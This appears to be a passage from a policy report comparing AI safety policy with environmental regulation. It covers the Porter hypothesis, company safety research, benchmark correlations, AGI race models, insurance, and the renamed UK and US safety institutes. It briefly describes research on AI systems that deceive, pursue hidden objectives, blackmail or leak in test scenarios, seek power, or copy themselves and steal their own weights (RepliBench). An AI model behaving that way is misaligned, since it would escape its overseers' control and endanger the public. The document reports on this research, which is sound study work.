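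Climate policy has been much less successful. Governments signed a climate treaty at Rio, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Oil, coal and gas are the main business of some of the world's largest companies, and almost everyone uses them. Progress has been fastest where companies have something to sell. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% in the 2010s, after governments in Germany, China and elsewhere had subsidised it for years. Jänicke had predicted that research could move the limits of ecological modernisation in this way. But demand for energy also grew, so much of the new solar power added to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. Cattle farming and aviation, which have few cheap alternatives, have changed little.

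Efforts to prevent species loss have fared worst. In 2010 governments set 20 biodiversity targets for 2020, and they met none of them in full. Companies cannot sell a replacement for an extinct species. Conservationists have often had to justify their work by its benefits to some other cause, such as poverty reduction. Roe (2008), in *Origins and evolution of the conservation-poverty debate*, discusses a later version of this argument, in which climate policy would pay to reduce deforestation, and notes that the details would affect both conservation and poor people living near the forests.

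| Harm | Main sources | Replacement that companies could sell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City air pollution | Power stations, factories, cars | Filters, catalytic converters, cleaner fuel | Large falls in rich countries |
| Ozone depletion | A few chemical companies | Other refrigerants | Near-complete phase-out |
| Climate change | Almost everyone | Solar power and batteries, but little for cattle or aviation | Emissions up more than 60% since 1990 |
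| Loss of species | Farming, logging, fishing, building | None | No target for 2020 met in full |

A similar pattern appears in the nine planetary boundaries, which Earth scientists define as limits beyond which human pressure on the planet becomes dangerous. In September 2025 they reported that people had crossed seven, including those for climate and biodiversity. The two still within safe limits were ozone depletion and aerosols, the tiny particles that make up much air pollution. The aerosol result is a global average, and dirty air still kills millions of people a year, most of them in poorer countries. Even so, the size of a harm is a poor predictor of how it is treated, and the availability of a substitute and the number of producers are better ones.

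"Sustainable development" also gave unsafe water a place in environmental policy that "conservation" hadn't. Unsafe water is as much an environmental problem as toxic waste, but environmentalists in rich countries had tended to overlook it. Brundtland's commission noted that about 60 million people, mostly children, had died of diarrhoeal diseases linked to unsafe water and malnutrition during the 900 days it worked. The chemical leak at Bhopal, which made headlines around the world in the same period, killed more than 2,000. In 2010, five years early, the world met its target of halving the share of people without better drinking water. The frame deserves only part of the credit, because economic growth in China and India did much of this.

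### What the Goals changed

In 2015 all UN member states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which include economic growth, clean water, climate and life on land. The states called the Goals "integrated and indivisible" so that countries would not pursue only the easy ones. One target is economic growth of at least 7% a year in the least developed countries.

In *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, Forestier and Kim (2020) found that governments gave some Goals more attention than others in national policies, although they had agreed that all were equally important. The study compared the progress reports that 19 countries with different income levels had submitted to the UN. *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), an account by GlobalGoals, the research project behind the study, adds that international organisations can also influence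 which projects go ahead, because they fund them. The study relied on what governments reported about themselves, which is better evidence of their priorities than of their spending.

A much larger review, published in 2022, drew on more than 3,000 studies of the Goals from 2016 to April 2021. Its researchers found that the Goals had mostly affected how officials understand and talk about sustainable development. They found only isolated cases of stricter policies, new laws or reallocated money. Because the Goals aren't legally binding, politicians could interpret them to suit plans they already had.

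This is fairly strong evidence that a shared official language can spread worldwide without changing much else. It is weaker evidence that the Goals displaced other environmental work, because if they moved little money, they can't have taken much from climate or biodiversity. The review also covers only the first five or six years, and budgets change more slowly than official language. But in 2025 the UN reported that only 35% of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, and that 18% had gone backwards since 2015. The pandemic and several wars explain some of that.

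### Whether an economic justification lasts

Supporters of economic framing sometimes argue that it makes a policy harder to reverse, because the workers and companies that benefit from the policy will defend it. Two recent cases test this argument.

In August 2022 the US Congress passed the largest climate law in the country's history and called it the Inflation Reduction Act. Earlier attempts to put a price on carbon had failed, and the new law instead offered roughly $370 billion, much of it as tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars and factories, with extra money for parts made in America. President Biden promoted it as a source of jobs and industry, hoping to persuade people whom climate warnings hadn't moved. Much of the investment went to districts that voted Republican, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal all of the credits.

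Most of those who were still in the House voted for the cuts anyway. In July 2025 Congress voted to end the credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. It kept support for nuclear and geothermal power, batteries and carbon capture. The economic argument protected the technologies that the next administration also wanted, and did little for the others. A health argument might not have done better, because the same administration moved to withdraw the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which federal climate rules for cars depended.

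The change in the European Union was slower and less dramatic. The European Commission presented its Green Deal in December 2019 as a growth strategy, and two years later the EU passed a law requiring a 55% cut in emissions by 2030. By 2025, after energy prices had risen and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had written a critical report on the economy, competitiveness had become the Commission's main theme. The Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the companies covered by sustainability reporting requirements, and governments agreed to deep cuts to those requirements that December. The EU also twice postponed a law against imports linked to deforestation. But it kept its binding climate targets and its carbon market, and offered new support to clean industry.

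Europe mostly kept the environmental measures that helped its own industry or were already law, and mostly weakened paperwork requirements for companies and protection for forests abroad. The Green Deal and its successor were both presented as promoting growth, so the framing hardly changed. Ministers changed their minds about which green measures promoted growth, and a policy that depends on that judgement can lose priority without anyone deciding that the harm matters less.

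### Whether poorer countries would have refused anything else

Defenders of the Rio compromise can reply that critics compare it with an ideal treaty that was never possible. Poorer countries had worried since 1972 that environmental rules would keep them poor. Bernstein, who does not admire the outcome, agrees that this fear had obstructed every attempt at consensus. On this view, a summit that asked poorer countries to accept limits on growth would have produced no climate treaty, no biodiversity treaty and no precautionary principle.

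The ozone treaty supports part of this argument, because agreement did depend on respecting the interests of poorer countries. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the change to other chemicals. But the ozone negotiators addressed those interests with money and extra time while keeping a fixed phase-out. At Rio, rich countries mainly offered the promise that growth and protection were compatible, and most of the money didn't arrive.

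Another summary from Washington State University describes critics in poorer countries who thought the Brundtland report's position didn't deal with their needs, and who worked with campaign groups from both North and South on an alternative. The concession that brought poorer countries in also met opposition in Washington, where the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol set limits in this way, and the United States never ratified it.

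Defenders of "sustainable development" are probably right that environmental policy had to be linked to development somehow, and critics are right that the link didn't have to be so vague. A compromise can state which harms it will reduce, by how much and who pays, as the Montreal Protocol did and the Rio Declaration didn't.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI policy resembles environmental policy in several of these respects. "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" are broad enough for people with opposed aims to sign the same text. Growth can also outpace improvements, as it did in Japan. If a company halves the rate at which its chatbots give dangerous advice while the number of conversations quadruples, the total amount of dangerous advice doubles. And companies can already sell remedies for some AI harms, such as fraud detection or more accurate models, but not for loss of control,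 deskilling or addiction.

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, which makes AI look more like ozone than climate change in this respect. A treaty among their governments could cover nearly all of these companies. These governments are among the richest and most powerful, so they would have little need for a fund like the one that persuaded China and India to join the ozone treaty, but they would want assurance that their rivals were complying. If developers published the weights of such models, however, there would be many more sources to control, which would make AI more like climate change.

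Environmental damage is easier to measure than the risk of losing control of AI. British scientists had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, so they could show that it was disappearing. No instrument can measure the probability of losing control of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody can usefully estimate it. At Rio, governments agreed in principle that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The four US senators who wrote the 2024 AI roadmap took almost the opposite approach to artificial general intelligence, since they wanted committees to estimate the danger first and base policy on the result.

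Speed is a more serious difference. Twenty years passed between Stockholm and Rio, and thirteen between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for a treaty to work even after that delay. The G7 took twenty months to go from a code that lists weapons and self-copying models to a statement about prosperity that mentions neither. Solar power eventually gave governments a commercial remedy for carbon emissions, but if AI improves quickly, its dangers may change while governments wait for a similar remedy.

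Environmental policy has also relied on failures that people could survive and study. The ozone hole opened over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and the damage was reversible. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest AI has come to such a warning, because it was real, public and limited. But a pathogen designed with AI's help might come with no smaller warning first, and if a model escaped for good, its developers would not have decades to correct the mistake, as people did with the ozone layer.

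## Which safety work pays for itself

Economists have spent three decades testing whether rules that protect the public can also make companies richer. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that environmental rules often do. He and Claas van der Linde made the full case in 1995 in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, which Abiri cites to argue that well-designed AI rules speed up innovation. Safety rules for advanced AI are too new to test in a similar way, so the environmental evidence is the nearest guide.

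### The Porter hypothesis

Porter and van der Linde argued that pollution is often waste. A factory that releases a chemical into a river has paid for the chemical and then failed to use it. Managers overlook such losses because they have little time and incomplete information, and a new rule makes them look. At a dye plant in New Jersey, for example, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy changed its production process to meet environmental standards. The new process raised yields by 40% and saved $740,000 a year. They also cited a study of 181 waste-prevention measures at chemical plants, only one of which had raised costs overall. They claimed this only for good rules, which in their view set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it.

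Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney answered Porter and van der Linde in the same issue of the journal. The three economists argued that companies were free to adopt the cleaner process before the rule existed, and that if a company hadn't, the process probably wasn't worth the money. A few successful examples prove little when the total cost is large. American spending on pollution control came to about $100 billion in 1992, and the economists estimated that savings offset less than 2% of it. They also telephoned environmental managers at companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised. The managers agreed that some rules had saved money, but said that regulation as a whole had been a significant cost.

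Economists have since split the Porter hypothesis into a weak form, that rules cause some innovation, and a strong form, that the innovation repays the cost of complying. A company that has to cut its emissions may patent a better filter and still earn less than it would have without the rule, in which case only the weak form holds.

Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and Lanoie (2013), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, found fairly clear support for the weak form of the hypothesis and mixed results for the strong form, with more favorable results in newer studies that gave the innovations a few years to pay off. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) concluded that environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology and generally have small effects on competitiveness, but that the gains from innovation don't seem large enough to cover the costs. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 studies and found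 that the most common result was no significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for individual firms.

A country can gain from regulation even if the regulated companies lose, because the gains may go to other companies. Abiri writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Subsidies also helped both companies, but if the standards deserve the credit, they benefited newcomers while falling mainly on existing carmakers. A minister could reasonably call that a success for innovation, though an established carmaker could also reasonably have lobbied against the standards.

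The mechanism also applies to only some AI harms. A coding agent's mistakes are waste in Porter's sense, because the customer has paid for work that somebody must redo. But information on how to grow a pathogen isn't waste, so removing it from a model saves the company nothing and may make the model less useful to biologists.

### What AI companies choose to publish

The safety research that companies do when no rule requires it roughly indicates which safety work they expect to be profitable. Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked whether each of 11 kinds of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

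Training on human feedback, the largest category, does all of these. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, came next with 19 of the 80 papers. Customers hardly notice it, but it attracts talented staff and may help engineers design better models. Three papers covered power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather money, access or other resources as a step toward some further goal. Curbing it could make the product worse, because much of an agent's value comes from its ability to make long plans and pursue them persistently. Nine papers covered safety tests. A company that designs its own tests can satisfy regulators, but it also has a reason to make them easy to pass.

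Delaney and colleagues named three neglected approaches that they didn't expect companies to take up later. One was building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave so that they can test remedies. This part of the forecast was wrong. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then challenged colleagues to discover what it was. The forecast probably failed partly because of the values of companies' founders and staff, which Delaney and colleagues had left out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of research.

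Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger count, covering more companies and a longer period, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias", then used a language model to remove false matches and sort the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

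Companies' safety research moved away from mistakes and harms in products on sale and toward alignment and testing models before release. We would expect the opposite if companies simply followed their customers. Their attention to bias also declined, leaving the subject mainly to universities. A search for risky uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers and copyright, found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output on generative AI, and 217 university papers, or 6% of the universities' output. Companies published about eight papers on misinformation, while the universities published 53. Six company papers dealt with behaviour such as persuasion and flattery, and none dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

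This is evidence against the simple view that companies neglect alignment in favor of safety work that is easier to sell. But it isn't strong evidence that they were preparing for loss of control, because the study's "alignment" category includes making systems functional and helpful, which is ordinary product development. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk, but a count of papers can't separate the effects of the two.

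Published papers are also a poor measure of spending. A company that sells chatbots has good reason to study their false answers but little reason to publish what it finds, because someone may use the findings in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues make a similar point about companies' records of how people use their products, which can reveal bias or manipulation. The count may therefore greatly understate companies' work on product harms. On the other hand, only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers found in the search for risky uses were about safety.

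### Whether better models are safer anyway

Some safety improvements need no safety budget, because they come with a better model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They took dozens of models' results on benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and calculated the single score that best summarised the differences between models. Among the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in their results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give 100%, exactly opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about 0%.

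For comparison, the capability tests agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. In every row of this table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark rewards | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answers that people like | 62% to 79% |
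| Treating groups alike in hiring, lending and similar decisions | 33% |
| Resisting prompts that trick a model past its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company that only wants to sell a better chatbot will do well on these and can call the result progress on safety, even if nobody there worked on it. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, the same investment makes scores worse, so somebody has to pay for safety work to keep the danger from growing. The benchmark in the last row measures what a model knows, not what it will tell a user. Filters and training to refuse can still block the answers, but the need for them grows as models improve.

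The research behind the high scores can still be valuable despite these correlations. Training on human feedback may have made models both more capable and less likely to give harmful answers, and the test can't separate the two effects. The models are also old.

Later studies support the warning but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different social groups. Its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A company can therefore seem to have made its model fairer when it has mainly made it better at reasoning. Benchmarks for the same kind of safety also often ranked models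 differently, so whether a model looks safe can depend on which test the company picks.

A score can mislead even without any improvement in the model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, called F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall):

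F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, because it catches every unsafe record, and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour with their scores on two knowledge tests. More knowledgeable models did better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60, where 1 is a perfect match) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These figures are rough because they come from about 20 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more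 on their own. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how safely they behave (a correlation of about 0.10). None of these studies gives a company reason to expect its agents to behave better just because they are more capable.

Most benchmarks also don't measure how bad a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 of them, found that 79% only count passes and failures. If a model fails 50 times by insulting the user and once by explaining how to spread a disease, a team that wants a better score will fix the insults.

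### When rivals are racing

A company may also have to choose between safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), each dividing limited resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

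As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. They do so because, as Dziuda told UChicago News, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

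In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning the race to AGI is worth 100 to a company, and AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every company 1,000. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 200. A company that joins with an even chance of winning has the same expected loss from catastrophe, but it also has a 40% chance (half of 80%) of winning safely, which is worth 40. Its expected loss is therefore 160, so it joins. Even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 23%, joining would still be slightly better than staying out. Both companies would prefer that neither built AGI, since they would then lose nothing.

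In the model, extra resources always speed up AGI. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can afford to spend on both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry. The model also suggests that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

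Acting alone looks less promising in other models. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common limit on their research would stretch that to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Requiring each laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no other limit on racing, would cut it only to about 54%. When one laboratory slows down by itself, the others slow down only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model it therefore doesn't slow the race, though the audits could still reduce the danger.

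Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. The comparison between policies is more useful than any one figure, but it also depends on the model's assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time.

Racing is avoidable in some of these models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, and when the danger is moderate, both racing and holding back can be stable. Each firm holds back because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

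Companies investing heavily in AI have a financial reason to move fast. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they'll need to outpace competitors to earn it back.

In Gan's model, the common limit maximises the laboratories' combined payoff, so a rule binding all of them to it would leave them better off as a group. This resembles the strong form of the Porter hypothesis, but the laboratories gain because the rule slows innovation rather than causing it. A government that judged rules by their effect on the pace of innovation would reject this one, even if the laboratories privately wanted it.

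### Insurance as a price on disaster

An insurer that has promised to cover a disaster has a reason to care about losses far greater than the insured company's value. In the earlier hypothetical example, full cover would raise the value of loss-of-control research to the company from 2 to 60, if the insurer lowered the premium to match the reduced risk.

Insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay for their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, pay for safety research, or lobby for stricter laws. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

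Trout expects insurance to help little with small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish those. It could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where the argument from trust is weakest. But AI companies are unlikely to buy enough of this cover voluntarily, and ordinary policies usually exclude such catastrophes. Trout therefore wants a law that requires insurance only for catastrophic risks and leads a few major developers to share one specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. The law would stop a developer from setting up an insurer just to cover itself. Trout thinks a broad, shallow requirement covering routine risks would be worse.

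Catastrophic AI risk is hard to price because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a premium. In the past, insurers have also sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or accepted box-ticking instead of real precautions. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

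American nuclear reactor operators have to buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and share the cost of any larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in all. This gives insurers and operators a financial reason to prevent accidents, but federal law limits operators' liability beyond that amount, so the public bears much of the risk of the worst ones. Insurance for AI would have the same gap, and nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. Insurance could still help with extreme risks if inspectors caught the small escapes by AI systems that might precede a large one.

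### Selling safety as a service

Britain has tried to build an industry around checking AI systems, which it calls AI assurance. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms in Britain that sold such services or tools. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed just over £1 billion to the economy. The department thought that contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, and the others combined it with different work, such as consultancy or AI development.

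Firms that check AI systems offer bias audits, assessments of a system's likely effects, performance tests, and checks against standards or data protection law. A bank or hospital might buy these before it uses a system on the public. It has no reason to find out whether its appointment-booking software could help someone design a nerve agent. The company that trained the underlying model does have a reason, but the tests need rare expertise and access to unreleased models, and in Britain much of this work falls to a government institute. The market covers alignment risk in a few cases. OpenAI used Apollo Research, a London organisation, to test its o1 model for deception before release in 2024. Only a handful of developers could ever buy that service.

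The department also found that buyers often don't understand the risks well enough to know what to ask for, and that assurance firms struggle to get information about the systems they check. In 2025 it promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and began work on professional standards.

Sales may depend heavily on the law. New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The law gives employers much freedom to decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. Still, if fair hiring software were good for business in itself, more employers would probably have advertised their audit results.

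### Sorting the harms

None of this evidence measures profit directly, so the ratings below are judgements about how likely a company is to recover the cost of reducing each harm.

| Harm | Who might pay to reduce it | Evidence that it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Product failures | Customers, who notice mistakes | Fairly strong |
| Fraud and cyberattack | Customers, for their own protection | Mixed: fairly strong for customers, weak for outsiders |
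| Discrimination and privacy breaches | Buyers who fear a lawsuit or have to pass an audit | Weak without a law |
| Harm to children | Parents, and companies that fear lawsuits | Weak |
| Misuse for weapons | Governments; few private customers | Very weak |
| Alignment and loss of control | Customers, for models that follow instructions | Mixed: fairly strong for everyday obedience, very weak for hidden aims or delay |

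The rating for children is the least certain. Families have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over bots they say were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Verdicts or settlements could make safer products worth the money. But a chatbot that people find hard to leave earns more, and Strauss and colleagues note that Meta loosened its limits on romantic role-play despite the lawsuits.

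The rating for weapons doesn't mean that companies do nothing, only that sales are a poor explanation for the filters they have added.

An insurer could supply the missing evidence. If it charged a developer with better safeguards against misuse or loss of control a lower premium than an otherwise similar developer, the difference would be a market price for that safety work.

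## What happened to the renamed safety institutes

Few private customers will pay to find out whether an AI model could help someone make a nerve agent or could escape from its developers, so governments do most of this testing outside the AI companies. Britain and the United States founded institutes for it in November 2023 and removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Comparing each institute before and after the change is the closest available test of how new language affects safety work, as long as the comparison also covers instructions, funding, staff and publications.

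### The work before 2025

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its purpose as reducing the risks of AI models, with an emphasis on watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can identify it), according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. It also hired the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to design tests of abilities that could threaten national security. In late 2024 it published tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models, run with the British institute, that covered biology, cyberattack and software development. The institute gave bias less attention, though it asked outside researchers, in an agreement, to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for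 the institute that year.

The British institute's progress report of February 2024 described four early studies on misuse, the strength of models' safeguards, bias in models' answers, and autonomous systems, the topic closest to loss of control. The institute therefore had work on both bias and loss of control that could later be cut. In the United States, work on loss of control hardly went beyond testing whether models could do AI research.

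### Britain keeps loss of control and drops bias

The British government announced the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under a headline about tackling security risks "to unleash growth". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. But the announcement also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Dropping the focus on bias was a loss, because a study of bias had been among the institute's first results a year earlier.

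Work on loss of control fared much better. In April 2025 the institute's researchers published RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and stealing its own weights. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned in a statement carried by the technology news site DIGIT that "misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

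Ministers gave a different reason for the same project, saying it would support the Plan for Change, the UK government's programme for growth and better public services, by helping to "unlock the full benefits of AI" and strengthen national security. The fund started with £15 million. By February 2026, after OpenAI added £5.6 million, it had £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Ministers said then that alignment research built public trust in a technology that was delivering new jobs.

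This argument is weak because customers can't tell whether a model has hidden aims, but it was still useful. The institute's scientists wanted to study loss of control, and ministers could announce that research by talking about trust and jobs. Supporters of the innovation frame expect this kind of result.

The Alignment Project was also larger than the institute's earlier programme for harms that are easier to explain. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes that programme as a £5 million fund for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure, with grants of up to £200,000. Alignment grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes the aim to applicants as AI that would "remain under human control at every step".

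There are two reasons for caution about this success. Part of the money comes from AI companies, and the project also includes venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions", as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. Investors will prefer alignment research that leads to products, though the grants don't have that restriction. The fund may also turn out to be a single round. The AI Security Institute says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

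### How Britain pays for the institute

The institute's own budget did less well than its alignment fund. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that runs the institute, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to "maintain current operations". Inflation would reduce the real value of that flat budget. Over the same period, DSIT planned to more than double the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research, from £184 million to £400 million. The institute would get £240 million, or about 0.4%, of the £55.4 billion in research spending that DSIT itemised for the four years.

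DSIT's annual report (2026) supports the critics' worry about counting adoption, since it lists business adoption of AI among the department's official measures of success. The institute's work comes under another aim, "technology you can trust", whose only measure is the percentage of adults who say they recently encountered harmful content or behaviour online. That percentage would be the same whether or not the institute discovered that a model helps people make pathogens.

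Even so, the institute grew. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had signed agreements with the main developers for access to their systems. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* included results on self-copying. The institute dropped freedom of speech as a focus but continued some work on AI's effects on society, including manipulation. It features a study of nearly 77,000 people, published in *Science*, on how chatbots change political opinions.

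In October 2026 the UK government announced about £600 million in AI funding, most of it for defence against threats to health and security, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The largest share went to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The AI Security Institute received an additional £120 million, twice its planned annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

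Ministers presented this spending as both security and economic policy within a fortnight. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures in the language of defence. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the new money in a package that was also meant to bring AI's opportunities to "every postcode" and help British AI firms grow. The government argued that the economy would gain from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

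This is by far the largest sum either government has justified in this way, and most of it funds work on dangers that few private customers pay to address. But the timing suggests that growth wasn't the main motive. Ministers allocated the money after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during tests, and less than a year after DSIT made similar arguments about growth but planned a flat budget for the institute.

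### America's centre for standards

The American institute began to change before it was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* magazine reported that NIST's new agreement with the institute's outside researchers no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, that June. He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators.

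Lutnick's instructions went further than the British ones. Besides testing for "demonstrable risks", CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. The British institute has no comparable duty to oppose other countries' safety rules. In March 2026, NIST presented a summary of CAISI's work with five priorities (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. None is named after a harm to the public, though secure deployment could cover several such harms.

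Some work still survived, and cooperation with companies grew. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the old institute. By June 2026 CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Officials had renegotiated the older agreements to follow Lutnick's directives. Companies may have found it easier to deal with an office that promised to defend them abroad, but they also had more reason to want official tests as their models became more dangerous.

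The innovation and security frames both affected what CAISI published. A March report by NIST (2026) on monitoring AI systems after release aims at "supporting confident AI adoption", a typical innovation argument, and covers faults that customers would notice. CAISI also published assessments of particular models that year, including two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The British institute tested the same two models to find out how soon dangerous hacking abilities reach models that anyone can download, and found that the two were four to seven months behind the best closed models. Under CAISI's mandate, by contrast, such tests are partly a way to track a rival. Presenting the work as security can therefore lead to quite different research, depending on whether officials worry more about an ability or about the country that has it.

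### No director and fewer reports

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, describes an office in trouble. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. Other staff have also left.

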